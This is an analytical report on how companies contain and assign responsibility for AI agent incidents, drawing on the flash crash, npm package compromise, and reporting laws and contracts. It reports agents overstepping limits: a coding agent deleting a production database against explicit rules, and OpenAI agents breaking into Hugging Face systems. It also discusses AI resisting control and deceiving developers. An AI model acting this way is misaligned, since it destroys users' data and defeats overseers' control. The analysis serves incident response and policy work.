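Likhith recommends a waiting period before installing new versions. StepSecurity has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a check that sets the period at two days by default, but the reasoning is good. A waiting period works without anyone else's cooperation, and automatic scanners can find a bad release before any customer installs it, as StepSecurity's did in 14 minutes. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so staff need a way to make exceptions.

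OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists the package in a form that security tools can check automatically, but it appeared on 19 February, too late to stop the first installations and almost two days after Cline had withdrawn the release.

A stricter publishing rule would have worked sooner. Cline's legitimate releases carried signed proof of which pipeline had built them, but version 2.3.0 had none. According to Plate, Cline had apparently left the older, token-based publishing method switched on. Switching it off would have made the stolen token useless for publishing, even though Cline had deleted the wrong token and left the stolen one active.

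### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets offer older evidence about cascades between programs. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' report on how it began. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders' programs passed contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

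On May 6, 2010, E-mini S&P 500 futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's system then paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, which gives buyers time to return. However, this one case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

Many individual shares kept falling. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), Duffy told Congress that the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, which sent orders to electronic markets with fewer buyers. He chaired the company that ran the futures exchange, so he had an interest in praising its pause over other exchanges' measures. But the regulators also counted more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm, and found that many firms' programs had stopped trading when they reached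 their own safety limits, which left even fewer buyers.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a more detailed branching model to price changes in the same futures. They estimated that each change triggered an average of 0.72 others before the crash and 0.95 at its peak. By the formula above, one outside event would lead to about 3.6 price changes before the crash and 20 at its peak. The average did not rise this way during a similar fall on 27 April 2010, after a downgrade of Greece's debt, which suggests that outside news drove that fall.

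*Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes later work that disputes Filimonov and Sornette's finding that the ratio rose over the long term and puts it steadily close to 1. If researchers with years of detailed market records can't agree on the ratio, a company is unlikely to know r for its agents during an incident, so it should block far more than its best estimate requires.

### What trading halts have achieved since

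Rules for halting the whole market already existed on 6 May, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. In June 2010, the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. The pause applied on every exchange at once, so orders couldn't move to a weaker one. In 2012, the SEC approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012).

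Halts can still cause trouble elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, trading halted 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most such products are funds that hold many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards had kept nearly half of the funds' underlying securities from trading at the New York opening. Without those prices, it was hard to tell what the funds were worth, and their own prices fell until they set off more halts. But a fund that held only Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, so the New York safeguards can't fully explain the volatility.

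Halting the whole market seems to have worked better in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, which studied those halts for the exchanges, concluded that they appeared to calm trading without causing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and nobody could observe the same market without a halt. The SEC made the rules permanent in 2022.

Agents have no equivalent of a market-wide halt. Share trades pass through a limited number of markets, and one regulator can require all of them to stop trading at the same time. Nobody has that power over the emails, orders and software updates that pass between companies' agents. The nearest substitutes are services that many companies share, such as package registries, email providers and payment networks.

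### Grading the response to a loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a scale for much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The scale grades accidents on two axes. The first combines the speed of events with how tightly systems depend on each other (coupling), and the second is how deeply AI is built into infrastructure (entrenchment). For an AI system that deliberately resists control, the first axis is replaced by the system's strategic capability.

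The responses fall into three classes. Class 0 affects at most about one data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, such as networks or whole cloud regions. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, possibly including power. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. Against deliberate resistance, people would authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

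Entrenchment is a useful measure because it indicates how much harm a shutdown would do. Combining speed with coupling is less helpful because, in the branching model, coupling helps determine whether a cascade grows, while speed determines how long responders have to act. A fast cascade may need no shutdown if it is already dying out, but a slow one that is growing needs a response, though people have time to choose it.

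It is also hard to tell early on whether an incident is an accident or deliberate resistance. Hugging Face cut off its intruders in July 2026 without knowing who or what they were. The Cline case fits neither category, because a person appears to have exploited an AI bot. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear, that the distinction between circuit breakers and escalation needs more work, and that the proposal doesn't cover detection or verification. Responders could start with the same reversible disconnection in every case and, once they know more, decide how much proof to require before reconnecting.

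Gruetzemacher suggests taking a Class 1 or Class 2 measure when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure itself would. For a growing cascade, that could be far too late. If a network shutdown would cost $10 million and the damage doubles every hour, an incident that has done $2 million in damage will pass $10 million in less than two and a half hours. Responders should compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage it would still prevent.

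## Who has to act: the model provider, the platform, the deployer or the affected service?

After an agent acts in an outside system, up to four companies share the ability to see, stop and repair what it did. A responder may therefore know which step would limit the damage but have to persuade another company to take it. The law and the companies' contracts divide the duty to act quite differently from the ability to act.

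### What each party can see, stop and repair

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can stop | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that goes into and comes out of the model, if it keeps it | The model's next decision | The model's future behaviour, but nothing in an outside system |
| Agent platform | The agent's runs and tool calls | A run, its sub-agents and its scheduled jobs | Its own checkpoints and the credentials it stores |
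| Deployer | The task it set and its own accounts | The agent's authority | Its own data, and the orders and messages sent in its name |
| Affected service | Every action it logs in its own system | The account, key or address the agent uses | Deleted or altered data, if it has a copy |

The model provider can cut off an agent wherever it is running, but it often knows the least about the harm. If a tool's output shows that a database was deleted, the provider can't tell whether it was a disposable copy or a company's only copy. The affected service knows what it lost, but may not know that an agent was involved.

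Who has to act also depends on where the harness, the program that executes the agent's tool calls, runs. OpenAI points out that when the harness runs on a company's own laptop or server, the company controls that machine and the provider only runs the model. The company can then kill the process itself, while the platform may have no way to do so. When the platform hosts the harness, the company may have to ask the platform to end the run. For each agent in use, OpenAI advises companies to write down who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what has to happen before work resumes.

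### The four companies in the PocketOS case

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database at Railway in nine seconds.

| Company | What it controlled beforehand | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model provider) | How the model treats destructive commands | Cut off the model, which would have restored nothing |
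| Cursor (agent platform) | The safeguards on its agent's commands | Help end the run and explain what the agent did |
| PocketOS (deployer) | The token on its disk and any backups outside Railway | Revoke the token, restore an old copy and help its customers |
| Railway (affected service) | What the token allowed and how fast a deletion took effect | Restore the recent data |

Only Railway could make the most important repair, restoring the data, because only Railway had a recent copy of the whole database. It kept that copy in case of hardware failures and natural disasters. Even if PocketOS had caused the whole problem, no other company could have helped. Leib reports that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, restored the data while blaming a "rogue customer AI". Responders should ask for a repair without waiting to settle who was at fault.

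### Who was to blame?

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane says that PocketOS had paid for the best model and written explicit safety rules for the project. The agent broke those rules. He faults Railway for an interface that deleted live data without requiring confirmation, and for letting a token made for managing web addresses do this. He put off discussing Anthropic's responsibility until a later post.

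Railway disputes part of this. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some limited to one project or one environment. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Tom's Hardware read his post as admitting some fault. A narrower token might not have protected PocketOS, because the project tokens he describes limit where a token works but not which operations it allows. One that covered the production environment could perhaps still have deleted the database.

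Many readers blamed Crane. Baba Aissa (2026) took the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") from one reader's comment. Below Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), one reader called the deletion a failing of PocketOS first and a red flag for Railway, while another thought the agent had caused it by acting without permission. genxjamerican (2026) argues in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* that Cursor, Anthropic and Railway all have to answer for their part, but that Crane's account leaves out his own.

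That last view seems closest to the truth. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway. But Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made by programs only after the incident, and that change protects every customer. The case against Cursor is harder to judge, because Crane's main evidence that the agent broke its rules is the agent's "confession".

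### Legal duties to report

No general law requires a company to report its agent's mistakes, but several laws require reports of particular harms. The one most likely to cover an ordinary mishap is not specific to AI.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), in force | The organisation that decides how the personal data is used | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it, where feasible |
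| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | The model provider | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The deployer tells the provider and the authorities, and the provider reports to the authorities | A serious incident | Immediately for the deployer, generally within 15 days for the provider |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
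| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A similar class of incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the accidental loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, even if nobody stole it. If PocketOS's customers, the car rental companies, had been in the EU, they would normally have been the controllers, which decide how the data is used, and PocketOS their processor, which handles it for them. Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. A rental company that heard from PocketOS at 09:00 on Saturday would have had until 09:00 on Tuesday to notify its regulator, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Getting the data back on Sunday would have lowered that risk, but the company would still have had to record the breach. It would have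 had to tell the renters only if the risk to them was high.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour notice deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version applies. US state breach laws mostly cover personal data that somebody obtained without permission, so a deletion alone usually doesn't trigger them.

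In the earlier example of the accounts agent, sending the price list to 40 suppliers would break no duty under the GDPR, however much it costs the company, because the list contains no personal data. Altering the 200 records would be a personal data breach if they describe identifiable people. The company would then have to record the breach, and report it if the wrong values could harm those people.

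The AI Act's duties are narrower. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A lost set of bookings would rarely qualify. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, suspend their use if they present a risk, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement covers these duties too. Article 26 also makes the deployer take on the provider's reporting duty if it can't reach the provider, a problem in many agent incidents.

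Duties for general-purpose models already apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its agents had entered Hugging Face, so its first report was due by 25 July if the code covered the models involved.

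SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at disasters. SB 53 covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. PocketOS's loss was far below these thresholds. Even the Hugging Face break-in doesn't clearly qualify, since nobody was hurt. It might count under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. California must also let the public report such incidents, so a service under attack could file a report without waiting for the developer.

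### What contracts promise

Most mishaps fall outside the AI laws, so contracts usually determine who has to help or pay. Standard terms put most of the burden on the deployer.

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who lets it execute code automatically is "solely responsible" for the effects, including data loss. Cursor limits its total liability to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. A customer who pays $40 a month and loses $50,000 of business could recover at most $240 from Cursor, and the terms also exclude lost profits. Larger companies may have negotiated a separate agreement.

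Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit liability to 12 months' fees and exclude lost data. Anthropic promises to defend its customers only against outsiders' intellectual property claims. A company that uses Claude through Cursor may not have even these rights, because Anthropic's customer is normally Cursor. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes for them. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT solely responsible for the actions they set up.

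Cloud hosts are writing similar rules. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) describes terms that make customers responsible for whatever an outside agent does with the access they gave it. Vercel's reason is that it can't determine afterwards which actions a customer knew about. That is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't explain why the customer should also bear the loss when the host's interface makes a mistake impossible to undo.

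These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. A car rental company that lost its bookings never accepted Cursor's terms. If it sued, a court would apply ordinary law on negligence and contracts. Some places also don't allow all of these limits.

The terms offer much less on help and evidence. Vercel provides activity logs, but neither Cursor nor Anthropic promises in its clauses on customer content to preserve an agent's transcript after an incident. Under the GDPR, however, a processor's contract must require it to help the controller meet its duties after a breach. A deployer that wants more should negotiate it in advance, starting with an emergency contact, a deadline for ending a run on request, and a duty to keep transcripts and logs for a set period.

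### How much should fall on the deployer?

OpenAI's guide for companies says that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This rule suits OpenAI, which sells models, but there is also a good argument for it. Only the deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do, and the deployer chooses what the agent can reach. The agent's request to delete a database looked the same to Railway as a legitimate one. The rule can also make OpenAI responsible, since OpenAI was the deployer in the Hugging Face case.

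The argument for shifting more responsibility away from deployers is that they can't fix most of what goes wrong. PocketOS, for example, couldn't retrain Claude or add a delay to Railway's interface. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the limits have to be in the systems it acts on. The New York enforcement attorney's proposal to make AI providers bear such losses goes further, but it would give deployers less reason to keep powerful tokens away from agents.

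OpenAI's own guide has a better division of responsibility further on. A platform that runs the agent is responsible for securing its service and any credentials it stores, while the company using it is responsible for what access it grants. The same principle would make hosts responsible for deletions they could have made reversible, and model providers responsible for dangerous behavior that recurs across many customers. It won't settle every case, because sometimes two companies could each have prevented the same loss, as PocketOS and Railway could have.

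EU law will soon shift some of the burden from consumers to manufacturers. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective agent destroys someone's family photographs, its maker may have to pay without proof of negligence, and can't exclude this liability in its terms. The directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help a company like PocketOS.

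### Why help arrives late

Crane got Railway's attention by posting on X. Under the current tiers in Railway's *Support*, Pro customers usually get a reply within 72 hours, and only customers who spend at least $5,000 a month can get a one-hour response at any time of day. In *SLA that Railway offers*, a Railway employee confirmed that the Pro plan has no guaranteed level of service. Crane doesn't say which plan PocketOS had, and the tiers may have been different in April.

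Support can take 72 hours to reply, which is longer than Railway's 48-hour deletion delay. Customers who can undo the deletion from the dashboard don't need support, but those who are locked out, or don't understand what the agent deleted, could get a reply a day after the data is gone. Hosts could fix this cheaply by letting any customer freeze a pending deletion with an automatic request, and by charging for the expert help that follows.

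When a service doesn't know whose agent it is dealing with, as happened at Hugging Face, it doesn't know whom to contact. Victims can also be hard to reach. Anthropic at first got through to only two of the three organisations it tried to notify.

Companies that investigate separately can also give different accounts of the same attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* compares the two companies' first statements. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that made its systems run code. The agents had used both routes, so each first statement was incomplete. Staff at a third service who read only one of them might have checked for the wrong kind of break-in.

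### Shared contacts and stop requests

Websites can use the security.txt standard to publish an address where outsiders can report security problems. An agent has no website of its own, but the identifiers that Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose could lead to its operator. For agents that use other people's credentials, each large model provider could run a desk that accepts log entries from a service under attack and searches for matching activity among the provider's own agents. Such a desk could have quickly recognised the OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence.

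Once a service knows whom to contact, it could send a stop request, asking another company to pause an agent. The request should normally go to the platform or deployer before the model provider. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer's access if one of that customer's users breaks its usage policy, and free it from liability for the resulting losses. But if the customer is Cursor, suspending its access to stop one agent could cut off many other people.

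Stop requests are also easy to abuse, since a rival or a thief could send a false one. The receiver should therefore check who sent it and pause only the agent it names. Even then, the receiver often has to decide before it knows whether the complaint is true. If a pause would prevent harm H when the complaint is true and cost C when it is false, the pause is worthwhile when the chance that the complaint is true is above

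C ÷ (H + C).

If half an hour's pause would cost a legitimate business $500, and a runaway agent could do $20,000 of damage in the same time, the platform should pause the agent whenever the chance that the complaint is right exceeds 500 ÷ 20,500, or about 2.4%. It should therefore pause the agent even if it thinks the complaint is probably mistaken. The threshold is higher for an agent in the middle of a trade or a hospital task, because a mistaken pause would do much more harm. Nothing in Anthropic's or Cursor's terms obliges either company to act on an outsider's request. A contract or a law could require them to answer such a request within, say, 30 minutes, and still leave the decision to them.

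### Who should investigate?

METR wants independent investigations of the worst incidents. Investigators could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR also wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents at four leading companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

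This would be most useful when the main uncertainty is about the model, as it was at Hugging Face. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts. Those early findings matter more for containment, because other services need to know within days what to look for.

The PocketOS case needed a different kind of investigation because the model's behaviour was only part of the cause. The others were a forgotten token, a missing delay and a backup that nobody outside Railway knew about. An investigator with full access to Anthropic alone would have missed most of this. Companies may be reluctant to share records with one another when a lawsuit could follow, and Crane had contacted lawyers by the day after the deletion. US aviation law reduces a similar conflict by barring the use of the accident board's reports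 in civil suits for damages. A comparable rule for agent incidents would let one investigator collect evidence from all four companies, and those who suffered losses could still sue using the underlying records.
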